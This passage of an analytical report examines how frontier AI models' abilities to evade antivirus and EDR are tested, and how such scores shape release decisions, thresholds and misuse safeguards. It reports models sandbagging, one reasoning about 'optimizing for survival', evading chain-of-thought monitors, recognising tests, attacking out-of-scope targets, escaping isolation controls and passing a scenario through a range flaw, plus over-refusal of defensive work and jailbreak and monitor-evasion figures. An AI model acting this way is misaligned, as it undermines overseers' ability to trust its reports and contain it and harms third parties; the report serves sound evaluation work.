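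The remaining explanation is that the models really are unreliable at avoiding detection. Irregular, which could see the individual runs, named operational security as a weakness of both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Skill at stealth could plausibly lag behind skill at breaking in because a model learns immediately whether an exploit worked, whereas an intruder often can't tell which action somebody noticed.

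OpenAI's tests of whether models can hide misbehaviour from AI monitors offer indirect, mixed evidence. In one task, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra's attempt to hide them was more conspicuous, so a monitor with access only to the models' actions caught it more often. In other tests, Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that could read only its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Antivirus software and EDR have no access to that reasoning, so the first result is closer to the problem an intruder faces. Astra was the more capable hacker but was worse at hiding in that task, which suggests that the two skills can develop separately.

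A real weakness in reliability fits the record best, though a few hard challenges probably account for part of Astra's score. To settle the question, readers would need the number of runs and successes for each challenge, and the reason each unsuccessful run failed (an alert, a refusal, a technical mistake or an exhausted budget). Irregular could publish this data without describing the challenges by giving them neutral labels.

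### Errors that make a score too low

Some errors make a model look less capable than it is. Refusals are the easiest to demonstrate, although the clearest published example comes from biology. On an OpenAI test of practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.2 Thinking seemed to do worse than the models around it because it refused, or gave a deliberately limited answer, 30% of the time, compared with 6% for GPT-5.1-Codex and 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Astra scored 48% on a test of correcting faulty laboratory protocols and 63% after OpenAI adjusted for refusals, a 15-point difference that is nearly twice the whole spread of the Evasion scores.

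Evaluators can correct for refusals in more than one way. Suppose a model is given 100 tasks, succeeds at 40, fails at 40 and refuses 20. Its raw score is 40%. Leaving out the refusals raises the score to 50%, which is fair if the refused tasks were about as hard as the rest. Counting every refusal as a success gives 60%, which is probably too high but is the cautious choice when a developer wants to rule out a dangerous ability. OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold in biology.

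A better method is to test a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI gave AISI and CAISI a version of GPT-5.5 like this. CAISI's experts used the release version and switched to the low-refusal version when the first one refused. This gives a better estimate of what an attacker could do after getting past the model's refusals, though the extra training that removes refusals may change other abilities.

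Limiting a model's time or compute also lowers its score. When OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser, with up to 64 subordinate agents to help, it took 29 hours to produce its first working attack, so a test that ended after a day would have recorded a failure. The attack worked only on a build that lacked some of the browser's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release.

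Weak elicitation has the same effect as a small budget. After GPT-5.2-Codex solved none of Irregular's long scenarios, Irregular cautioned that finding the model's upper limit might require other harnesses and elicitation methods. For FrontierCyber, its test on real software and hardware, Irregular now reports the success rate of whichever harness did best. This rule is sensible for Evasion too, because an attacker will keep whichever setup works, but Irregular doesn't say whether it follows the rule there.

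A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases it reasoned explicitly about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can underperform undetected when testers push it to. This gives developers less reason to trust a low score, although it doesn't show that Astra is inclined to underperform.

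Sandbagging is an unlikely cause of Astra's Evasion score. Failing two Evasion challenges would do little to help a model avoid restrictions if it also scored 100% in the other two domains and did well enough in other tests to reach OpenAI's highest level of concern for cybersecurity.

A model's awareness of being tested is harder to account for, because it can raise or lower a score. In Apollo's tests at a high reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning showed this awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. In simulations of ordinary coding work inside OpenAI, it was 9.6%. These rates include only awareness that the model put into words.

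A model that suspects it is being tested might hold back, or it might raise its score by searching for the solution that a puzzle's designer must have left. OpenAI mentions that a model may also act carelessly because it thinks it is in a toy environment. This matters particularly for stealth, because an agent that believes nobody is watching has no reason to be quiet. To measure whether an agent can avoid detection, the evaluator should tell it that alerts count against it, since a real attacker would instruct it to avoid them.

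### Errors that make a score too high

Weak defences are the most obvious reason for an inflated score. A network score applies only to the defences that were running, just as the functional evasion rate in file tests depends on which product examined the program. OpenAI's EDR Evasion scenario also lets the agent find and read the detection rules. Success there may not carry over to the commercial products that Prinos and Brush describe, which do not rely only on the customer's rules. An intruder who stole those rules would learn only part of what such a product might react to.

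OpenAI acknowledges that its cyber range has no defenders who could discover the agent and disrupt it. A human analyst could connect several weak signals that no single rule covers.

Flaws in the range can produce false passes. GPT-5.3-Codex once completed the EDR Evasion scenario through a flaw in the range. OpenAI then fixed the flaw, and the model's official result is a fail. Another scenario in the same range may have had a similar problem. OpenAI lists GPT-5.2-Codex as passing it, but found and repaired a weakness there during that model's release, and the next two models failed the scenario.

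OpenAI examined the runs and noticed what GPT-5.3-Codex had done, which a count of retrieved flags would not have revealed. Real networks have unintended flaws too, and an agent that finds one has shown a skill useful to an attacker. But it hasn't shown that it can avoid the detection rules, so the evaluator should record the success separately. ExploitGym, a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks, uses an automated judge that accepts a solution only if it used the intended flaw. An evasion test could include a similar check.

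A model can also raise its score by using clues in the test environment or recalling published material. OpenAI retired one biology test partly because early versions of a model had worked out how many answers were correct from the name of a setting in the test environment. In a cybersecurity benchmark, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, but remembered a different published flaw in the same software and used that instead. OpenAI thinks such recall may have inflated Astra's perfect score on the benchmark. Scores on an evasion test built on published detection rules could be inflated in the same way, because the model might remember the rules.

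Most of the known errors in the EDR Evasion scenario make the task easier for the agent, so a failure is more informative than a pass. Four models couldn't produce a valid success even though they could read the rules, wait out a lockout and try again. GPT-5.5's pass is weak evidence that it could work undetected in a company protected by a commercial EDR product and a security team.

### The comparison with malware analysis

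Malware analysts have long dealt with programs that act harmlessly when they detect a sandbox. Aonzo and colleagues argue that evaluators of AI agents now face the same problem. They think an agent could plausibly change its behaviour during a test if it works through many steps, can examine its environment with tools, and has been selected or trained under conditions that reward appearing safe. The agent only needs to infer whether it is being tested, and it can combine many small clues to do so.

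Aonzo and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues as evidence that a model can behave differently under different conditions. Hubinger's team trained language models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared, such as a different year in the prompt, and the hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. This shows that a model can retain such behaviour through testing, but not that the behaviour would develop without someone training it in. Aonzo and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

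The comparison between models and malware holds best for recognising a test. Astra often mentions in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and in AISI's simulations it sometimes correctly identified mistakes that gave the simulation away. Apollo didn't treat low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because Astra so often recognised that it was being evaluated and because the testing period was short. A malware analyst would be similarly cautious about a program that did nothing suspicious in a sandbox.

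The comparison with malware is weaker when it comes to motive. A malware author decides that the program should hide and writes the check that makes it do so. Aonzo and colleagues acknowledge this difference, noting that most agents are built for useful work and might cause harm only in certain circumstances. To hide its abilities from an evasion test, an agent would also need a reason to fail on purpose. Apollo's observations of GPT-5.3-Codex suggest that such reasoning can occur, but they come from question-and-answer tests in other subjects.

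A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave worse, unlike malware, which usually behaves better when it detects a sandbox. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs where the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know whether this made it more willing to attack. If it did, the test overstated how likely Astra would be to attack on a real network. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers acted outside their permitted scope after wrongly describing parts of a real environment as simulated.

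OpenAI's simulation of coding work provides some evidence that awareness of being tested doesn't fully explain Astra's better behaviour. Astra took about 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded cases where either model had mentioned being tested. If Astra had behaved well only when it recognised a test, the difference should have shrunk. However, this check can't detect awareness that a model doesn't mention.

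A malware analyst can take a program apart, find the instructions that check for a sandbox and disable them, but nobody can yet do this reliably with a language model. Evaluators can read the model's chain of thought instead, but this is useful only if it reflects what the model is doing. One OpenAI test asked models to follow arbitrary rules about how they wrote their reasoning. In medium-length samples, GPT-5.5 complied only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, but Astra did so 60.9% of the time. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might be able to do so for its own purposes, although OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

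Aonzo and colleagues recommend that evaluators:

- list what an agent can observe about its test and what it might gain by acting differently there;
- run the same tasks in several versions of the environment and report the worst result;
- let the agent use realistic systems while blocking any irreversible effects;
- watch for attempts to examine the test environment, limit them, and repeat tests unpredictably after release.

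Most of this advice applies to evasion tests. The "worst result" would be the highest evasion score, since a developer needs to know how well the model can evade detection. If a model scored 20% in one version of a range and 60% in another, reporting only the 40% average would hide that some detail of the environment tripled its success rate.

The advice to limit how much an agent examines its environment is harder to follow in an evasion test, because looking for monitoring is part of the task. Repeated checks of running programs, timing and system settings are a warning sign when an agent is supposed to be fixing a spreadsheet, but here the evaluator can't treat every such check as an attempt to find out whether this is a test. Blocking the checks would also lower the evasion score.

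## How test results affect the decision to release a model

Developers have to decide whether to release a model based on scores this imprecise. They can't wait for better ones, because most of the precautions needed after a worrying result have to be ready on the day of release.

### Why developers test before release

Safeguards take time to build. OpenAI says the ones it launched with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 took several teams months of work. It could start early because earlier models' scores had risen so fast. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. By December, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach "High", the second-highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI had less notice with GPT-6 Astra.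 Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested its protections.

A release is also hard to undo if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can keep a copy, and the developer cannot withdraw it or see how people use it. A company that runs the model on its own servers can still tighten filters, close accounts or take the model offline. Training the model to refuse harmful requests gives little lasting protection once the weights are public, because further training can remove the refusals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of large AI developers, lists this as a limitation of safety training. Further training can also add abilities, as Avery's did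 with Dante-7B, so a developer who plans to publish weights should test what the model can do after that kind of specialised training.

Early results also help defenders. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described a "defender's window", a limited period in which defenders can use advanced AI to strengthen their systems before the same offensive abilities become widely available. This argument is strongest for software flaws. If a model finds a flaw before release, the software's maker can fix it, and the fix protects against every later attacker who tries to use that flaw. Samples of evasive code are useful for less time, since a vendor that learns to detect one model's output may have to start again with the next model. A warning about evasion would probably be most useful to organisations that need time for slower improvements, such as putting EDR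 software on unprotected machines or hiring people to read its alerts.

For the most capable models, testing just before public release is too late. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's internal evaluations, with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI says they got past controls meant to isolate them. A developer therefore needs some idea of a model's abilities before its own staff use it widely.

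### From a score to a release decision

Several large developers have published frameworks that link test results to precautions. These frameworks center on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer has committed to stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for three kinds of ability, including cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at High could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a model at Critical could introduce unprecedented new ones. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development.

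A model can reach either cybersecurity level in one of two ways. The definitions use the term "zero-day exploit", meaning a working attack on a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

| Level | Finding and exploiting flaws | Carrying out whole attacks |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations | Automates complete operations against reasonably hardened targets |
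| Critical | Develops working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems, without human help | Devises and executes new kinds of complete attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal |

The High definition also has a general criterion, that the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", which the two routes are ways of meeting. None of the four entries mentions avoiding detection. Stealth is arguably part of carrying out a whole attack, because a well-defended target may be monitored. But a model can reach the threshold just by finding and exploiting enough flaws, and an evaluator can test that ability in a laboratory with no defender present.

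To judge whether a model is High, OpenAI used canary thresholds, or minimum scores on several tests. It studied past incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to increase the damage or avoid discovery. It assigned one benchmark to each skill. A model that falls short on any of them probably isn't High. If a model passes all three, OpenAI can no longer rule out High, though the model may still not be High because the tests are easier than real attacks.

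OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the test scores alongside other evidence, and the company's leadership decides on the classification. The committee then examines a report on the safeguards described in the next section and advises on whether they reduce the risk enough for release. OpenAI publishes only a summary of that report, partly because the details could help attackers.

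This process leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, says that the framework contains almost nothing about which tests count and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical abilities. Outsiders therefore have to infer from OpenAI's decisions how much each test matters. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), although it was still using the Critical level in November.

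### Why OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity, the first time it had done so at a launch. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three canary thresholds, which no earlier model had done.

GPT-5.3-Codex failed the EDR Evasion scenario, but this was one of 15 scenarios in OpenAI's cyber range, which was one of three benchmarks. The model passed 12 scenarios (80%), compared with 8 (53%) for GPT-5.2-Codex. Passing the EDR scenario would have raised its result only to 87%. OpenAI acknowledged that the model still failed the hardest scenarios involving defence evasion and network infrastructure, but considered the variety of its other successes consistent with a High rating.

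Avoiding discovery did formally count in the decision, as part of the third skill. OpenAI tested that skill with CVE-Bench, which has no defender and so cannot register an alert. The one scenario built around alerts did not decide the outcome. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it lacked operational consistency, yet GPT-5.3-Codex scored only 3 points higher on CVE-Bench. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102. OpenAI doesn't publish its canary thresholds, and the larger improvement on the cyber range may have mattered more.

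OpenAI placed GPT-5.3-Codex at High even though it failed the EDR scenario. GPT-5.5 later passed the scenario, but OpenAI still did not place it at Critical, the level above High.

### Why OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical

OpenAI reached its decision on Astra in stages. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and said it would arrange tests with government agencies and safety organisations. On 18 August, OpenAI still described the evidence as preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, and released the model two days later. OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as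 a precaution, but said it believed Astra had the capability.

The evidence was almost entirely about finding and exploiting flaws. Astra's perfect score on the ExploitBench benchmark was suspect, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI reports that in a separate test, based on the kinds of software in its internal systems, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and Sol on one. Astra also broke into a browser and, in less than 12 hours, gained higher permissions on a hardened operating system using flaws it had found itself.

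Irregular's results also improved, from 34 to 86 successes in 226 challenges on real software and hardware. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which seems to conflict with a classification that depends on hardened systems. The two companies may be using "hardened" differently. In one browser challenge, Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox, and it noted that the attack would need a further step to work under ordinary settings. OpenAI's experts reported an attack that escaped the sandbox of an official release. But one browser and one operating system are a small sample for a definition that requires "many" systems. OpenAI's case also depends on judgement about how far those successes, and Irregular's findings in phones and databases, would extend to other systems.

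A comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol shows that evasion contributed little to the higher classification. OpenAI had kept Sol below Critical because it could find flaws and build parts of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets without help. Irregular's Evasion averages for the two models differ by only one point. The higher classification reflected greater skill at exploiting flaws, and the lack of a meaningful change in the Evasion average did not count against it.

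By then, OpenAI had also retired CVE-Bench, its stand-in for measuring how well models avoid discovery, because recent models scored too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them. OpenAI's next Critical classification, for GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, had the same emphasis. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* lists 81 serious new flaws in the Firefox browser and working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, but mentions no evasion results. OpenAI released the model only to a small group of vetted customers.

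Evasion matters more in the part of OpenAI's risk assessment that covers harm without a malicious user. The OpenAI card for Astra lists evading safety or security controls among the unauthorised actions the model might take on its own. The ability to evade controls directly affects the safeguards against such actions, because several of them depend on a monitor noticing what the model does.

### Whether poor stealth should reassure a developer

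Poor stealth limits some attacks. Irregular listed operational security among GPT-5.6 Sol's weaknesses and concluded that the model was still unreliable at carrying out many kinds of operation from start to finish. A model that sets off alerts within the first hour is less useful for spying, which may require remaining in a network for months. It is also less useful for a major intrusion into international financial systems, one of the disasters that OpenAI plans for, which would probably require the attackers to stay hidden for some time.

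Ignoring a weakness in a model's capabilities can also lead to unnecessary restrictions. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and says they may sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. A developer that imposed the same restrictions on every model with a few strong scores would deny defenders useful tools without necessarily preventing much harm.

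How much protection poor stealth provides depends on how many targets would notice an intruder. Suppose a model breaks into 40% of the networks it attacks, whether or not anyone monitors them. If *w* is the share of networks with effective monitoring and *u* is the chance of finishing undetected in one of those, the overall success rate is

0.4 × (1 − *w* + *wu*).

| Share of networks with effective monitoring | Success if 10% of monitored attacks go undetected | Success if 50% do |
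|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 36% |
| 60% | 18% | 28% |
| 100% | 4% | 20% |

A fivefold improvement in stealth makes the attacker five times as successful if every target has effective monitoring, but only about a tenth more successful if a fifth of them do. Under the formula, risk can also rise while the evasion score stays the same. If the model's chance of breaking in doubles from 40% to 80%, every figure in the table doubles.

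Nobody has a good estimate of *w* for the networks that criminals attack, but it is well below 100%. The GeoServer case shows that a network can have EDR software and still not be monitored effectively. *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's account of its model Mythos Preview, describes the model as able to carry out complete attacks on small company networks with weak security, minimal monitoring and slow response. It also reports that the model failed to find new exploits in a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Many small businesses presumably have networks more like the weak ones than like the sandbox.

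Attackers can also handle evasion without the model's help. The Gentlemen already give their affiliates tools for disabling EDR, and an experienced group could use a model to find a way in and leave the stages that require stealth to people. For such a group, a model's weakness at evasion matters much less than its skill at exploits, which are scarcer and more expensive than evasion tools. Other attacks hardly need stealth. OpenAI's list of possible disasters includes a self-spreading exploit against widely used software, which could do most of its damage before defenders had time to respond, even if they detected it at once.

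A weakness found in testing may also disappear, as it did for OpenAI's models on Irregular's long scenarios. Evasion hasn't improved in that way so far, but users may find better harnesses than the evaluator did, and anyone with a model's weights can train it further. This is a bigger problem for published weights, because the developer of a hosted model can add safeguards if new evidence appears.

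Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", despite the model's flat Evasion score. The limitation it named was about hardened targets rather than stealth.

Evasion scores are more useful for judging who is at risk from a model than for deciding whether it needs safeguards at all. A model's poor stealth doesn't protect poorly monitored organisations, and the scores are too uncertain to offset strong evidence that the model can break in. If a model is good at exploits but bad at hiding, well-monitored banks have some protection that small companies lack, and improving those companies' monitoring would help more than it would against a stealthy model. A high score deserves more weight than a low one because it would mean that monitoring no longer provided much protection.

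### Other developers' thresholds

Other large developers define dangerous cyber ability in much the same way. The table summarises thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum collected in January 2026. Developers often revise the documents that set these thresholds, so the wording may have changed since.

| Developer | Ability that counts as dangerous | Names avoiding detection? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Greatly improving or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks, with new exploits, complex malware and large hard-to-detect intrusions as examples | Yes |
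| Google DeepMind | Giving enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale | No |
| Amazon | Helping a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | No |
| Meta | Automatically compromising a well-protected company network, exploiting critical new flaws before defenders can fix them, or enabling fraud on a large scale | No |
| Microsoft (its top level) | Helping a novice exploit major flaws, or helping experts develop new strategies against hardened targets | No |

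Of these developers, only Anthropic names stealth in its threshold, and only as one example among several. A model that could build new chains of zero-day exploits might therefore cross the threshold even if every security team noticed its attacks. Google DeepMind's threshold doesn't mention evasion but is broad enough to include it, since better stealth could increase the expected harm. But an evaluator would first have to estimate that increase, and a score such as 52% on a private set of challenges is a poor basis for the estimate.

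Definitions of a well-protected target can easily leave out monitoring. Meta's first criterion, for example, describes good protection as installing all software updates and requiring more than one proof of identity at login. These measures make a network harder to enter but don't help anyone notice an intruder who gets in. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers have not agreed on what counts as best security practice. If they agreed that a hardened target must have a working EDR product and somebody to respond to its alerts, several thresholds could cover evasion without being rewritten.

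The Forum finds that most frameworks focus on two dangers. One is a model that enables people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other is a model that can complete an attack without human help. It recommends checking whether a model is significantly better than other available resources at five tasks:

- planning an attack;
- discovering a new zero-day exploit;
- developing complex malware;
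- gaining higher permissions in a system;
- attacking a hardened target autonomously.

Evasion isn't on the list, although complex malware and attacks on hardened targets may involve it. The omission matters most for novices because, even with a working exploit, they may lack an experienced intruder's judgement about how to stay hidden.

Elsewhere in its report, the Forum does include staying hidden among the skills a cyber range can test. It also notes that ranges lack defenders, a gap developers would have to fix before evasion could count towards a threshold. The Forum advises developers to base decisions on several kinds of evidence, but says it is still unclear which combination would show that a model has crossed a threshold.

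### What the law requires

The law leaves most of these choices to developers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce these duties with fines. The accompanying voluntary code of practice lists cyber offence as a risk to assess. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. Neither law specifically requires testing against antivirus software or EDR. Testing by AISI in the UK and CAISI in the US has depended on agreements with developers. In October 2026, OpenAI was still urging governments to enact safety and security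 requirements and to strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before release.

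## Safeguards a developer can prepare before release

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with four layers of safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity, such as a request to rewrite a malicious program so that a particular antivirus product no longer flags it. The company trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, tracked each account's behaviour over time and offered verified defenders wider access.

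### Why testers and attackers make the same request

A person who asks a model for help evading antivirus software may have a good reason. A company that pays for endpoint detection and response (EDR) software needs to know whether an intruder could get past it, and the direct way to find out is to hire testers who try. If the testers use only malware that the antivirus software already recognises, the software will block it, and the company won't learn whether its EDR or its analysts would have caught a better-prepared intruder.

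Attackers can also claim that their work is red teaming, which is what the operator of the laboratory that Sophos found told the model. A classifier that is given only the conversation can't distinguish an honest tester from a liar who types the same words. The difference is whether the target's owner agreed to the test, and the evidence for that is usually in a contract outside the conversation.

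Research into software flaws can also serve both legitimate security work and attacks, but the case for allowing it is stronger because fixing a flaw protects every user. A sample that evades antivirus software mostly helps the client who ordered the test, unless someone shares it with the antivirus vendor.

Anthropic uses a similar argument to justify strict limits on evasion. The classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5 sort requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Bypassing antivirus or EDR software is prohibited, as is ransomware, because Anthropic thinks these abilities help attackers far more than defenders, though it concedes that defenders regularly use some of them, including evasion. Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems) and exploit development are high-risk dual use, which Anthropic also blocks in Fable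 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts. Reverse-engineering malware is benign, so defenders can still ask how an existing evasive program works.

OpenAI's categories depend more on the target. OpenAI classes executable malware for use on other people's systems as a harmful action, and complex exploitation work without malware or theft as high-risk dual use. It lists investigating ways around detection as a legitimate use of its trusted access programme. The same request for evasive code could therefore be classed as harmful or legitimate, depending on who owns the machine the code will run on.

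### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training is the first safeguard to affect a request. GPT-5.3-Codex answers low-risk security questions in full and refuses or limits its help with harmful ones. For high-risk dual-use requests, it gives what OpenAI calls a safe completion, which is as helpful as possible while leaving out the dangerous part. If a user asks it to disguise a malicious program, it might explain in general terms how antivirus software classifies files but decline to change the code.

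Refusals stop people who ask plainly and give up when the model turns them down. They are much weaker against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. MalwareBench, a benchmark published in 2025, tested 29 models using 320 malicious coding requirements, which it combined with 11 jailbreak methods to make 3,520 prompts. On average, the models refused about 61% of the malicious requests without jailbreaks and about 40% with them. These percentages measure only how often the models refused, and many of the answers may have contained code that didn't work or that any scanner would catch.

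Newer models resist jailbreaks better. In OpenAI's test on a fixed set of adversarial cybersecurity prompts, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0%. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because automated attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models. However, OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacker it had not used to produce Astra's training data, so Astra's score doesn't come only from recognising attacks it had already seen.

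A model can also get a high refusal score by refusing legitimate requests. OpenAI says some of the higher scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model that refused 87.5% of the same prompts, may reflect a general tendency to refuse. This problem particularly affects security professionals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them had been getting high refusal rates from leading models.

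Developers can also try to train a model without the ability. According to ITPro, Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing Claude Opus 4.7's cybersecurity abilities during training. If a model can't write evasive code, a jailbreak can't make it do so. But malware analysts also need a model that understands how malware hides, so this approach could hurt defenders more than refusals do, and verifying their identity wouldn't restore the missing ability.

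### Monitoring the conversation

If the model doesn't refuse to rewrite the program, a separate system can still block the answer. For GPT-5.3-Codex, a fast classifier first checks whether the conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, assigns the content to a risk category. The system covers the user's prompts, the model's outputs and its tool calls, which are the commands it issues to other software. Tool calls matter for evasion because an agent's messages may reveal little about its purpose while it repeatedly edits a program and tests it against a scanner.

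OpenAI set the first classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. The company tested the safety reasoner on difficult examples, including jailbreaks that an earlier version missed and borderline cases that experts labelled by hand.

| What the safety reasoner examined | Harmful or high-risk items it caught (recall) | Flagged items that were harmful or high-risk (precision) |
|---|---|---|
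| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

If the first classifier forwards 90% of harmful responses to the safety reasoner, and the safety reasoner catches 88.8% of those, the system catches about 80% overall. The rate on ordinary traffic could be higher, since OpenAI chose hard examples for the second test. The rate for evasion could also be lower, because the first classifier might not label a request to tidy up a program as cybersecurity.

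The low precision means that about three in four flagged responses were neither harmful nor high-risk. OpenAI accepts this to catch as many dangerous responses as it can. Antivirus vendors make the opposite choice, presumably because wrongly blocking a program does more damage than interrupting a conversation. But as with files, most conversations are harmless. Suppose one cybersecurity conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 88.8% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Only about 8% of the flagged conversations would be harmful. OpenAI lists this problem among its remaining risks because many false alarms can delay the discovery of a real attacker.

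Anthropic describes the same choice as setting a "safety margin". A request has to look clearly safe to get past the classifier, so the system blocks some benign and low-risk requests to make sure it catches dangerous ones. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

OpenAI has extended its monitoring since February 2026. For GPT-5.5, it began blocking users outside its trusted access programme from running large-scale automated searches for flaws and from chaining exploits. With GPT-5.6 it added activation classifiers, which look for patterns in the model's internal computations while it writes. If the patterns suggest harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output while a separate check determines whether to block it. These classifiers, which OpenAI also uses for Astra, could help when a user has disguised the request, since they don't depend only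 on its wording.

Monitoring cannot cover what happens after the code leaves the service. An attacker can ask for several ordinary components in separate conversations and assemble them privately. OpenAI calls this mosaic decomposition and describes it as under-studied. An attacker can also take working code from the model and make the evasive changes with other tools, so the conversation may contain no request for evasion.

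### Enforcement across an account's history

An account's history can reveal a purpose that isn't clear from any single request. One question about why a program triggered an alert is routine for a software developer, but forty versions of the same program in a week, each followed by a question about the latest alert, look more like the laboratory that Sophos found. OpenAI combines such signals for each account and refers some accounts to human experts. It can then warn the user, restrict the account's access to advanced abilities, or suspend or ban the account.

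In principle, repetition works against the attacker. If a monitor catches a share *r* of harmful responses and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses all of *n* harmful responses is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

With *r* at 88.8%, the chance that the monitor misses every response is about 11% for one response and 1.3% for two, if misses are independent. In practice they are not, because an attacker who finds a jailbreak that gets past the monitor will use it again, and the account may then look clean however many requests it makes. Enforcement is therefore most useful against attackers who are still searching for a jailbreak, since each failed attempt leaves a record.

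With recent models, developers have options between doing nothing and banning a user. OpenAI can make Astra refuse most of the dual-use requests it would normally answer if they come from accounts OpenAI considers higher risk. This limits the damage a malicious user can do, while an innocent user loses some answers but keeps the account. OpenAI still calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool, because valuable defensive work also triggers its monitors.

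A banned attacker can return under a new identity, and OpenAI acknowledges that its controls may not recognise them. Many people also use a model through another company's product, so the developer sees thousands of users as a single customer. OpenAI lets these companies attach an identifier to each end user's traffic, so it can act against one person without cutting off everyone else.

Enforcement often comes after some harm has occurred. When Anthropic discovered a criminal operation using its model Claude, it banned the accounts, built a classifier to detect that kind of activity and shared technical indicators with the authorities (Anthropic, 2025). Its September 2026 report describes further operations that it disrupted over six months, some run by suspected state-sponsored groups. Anthropic (2026) adds that persistent attackers continuously test its safeguards. These reports show that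 enforcement catches real attackers, but nobody knows how many it misses.

### Trusted access

Trusted access schemes give verified security professionals abilities that the developer withholds from other users. These schemes address the dual-use problem more directly than the other safeguards because they use information from outside the conversation, such as who the users are, where they work, and whether they have promised to attack only systems they have permission to test.

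The level of access can make a large difference to defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level cybersecurity guardrails from general models, though the models can still refuse. Daybreak Red provides models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less. On a set of advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue makes more difference to less extreme work. In OpenAI's test of authorised red teaming, it raised Astra's completion rate from 7.4% to 76.9%.

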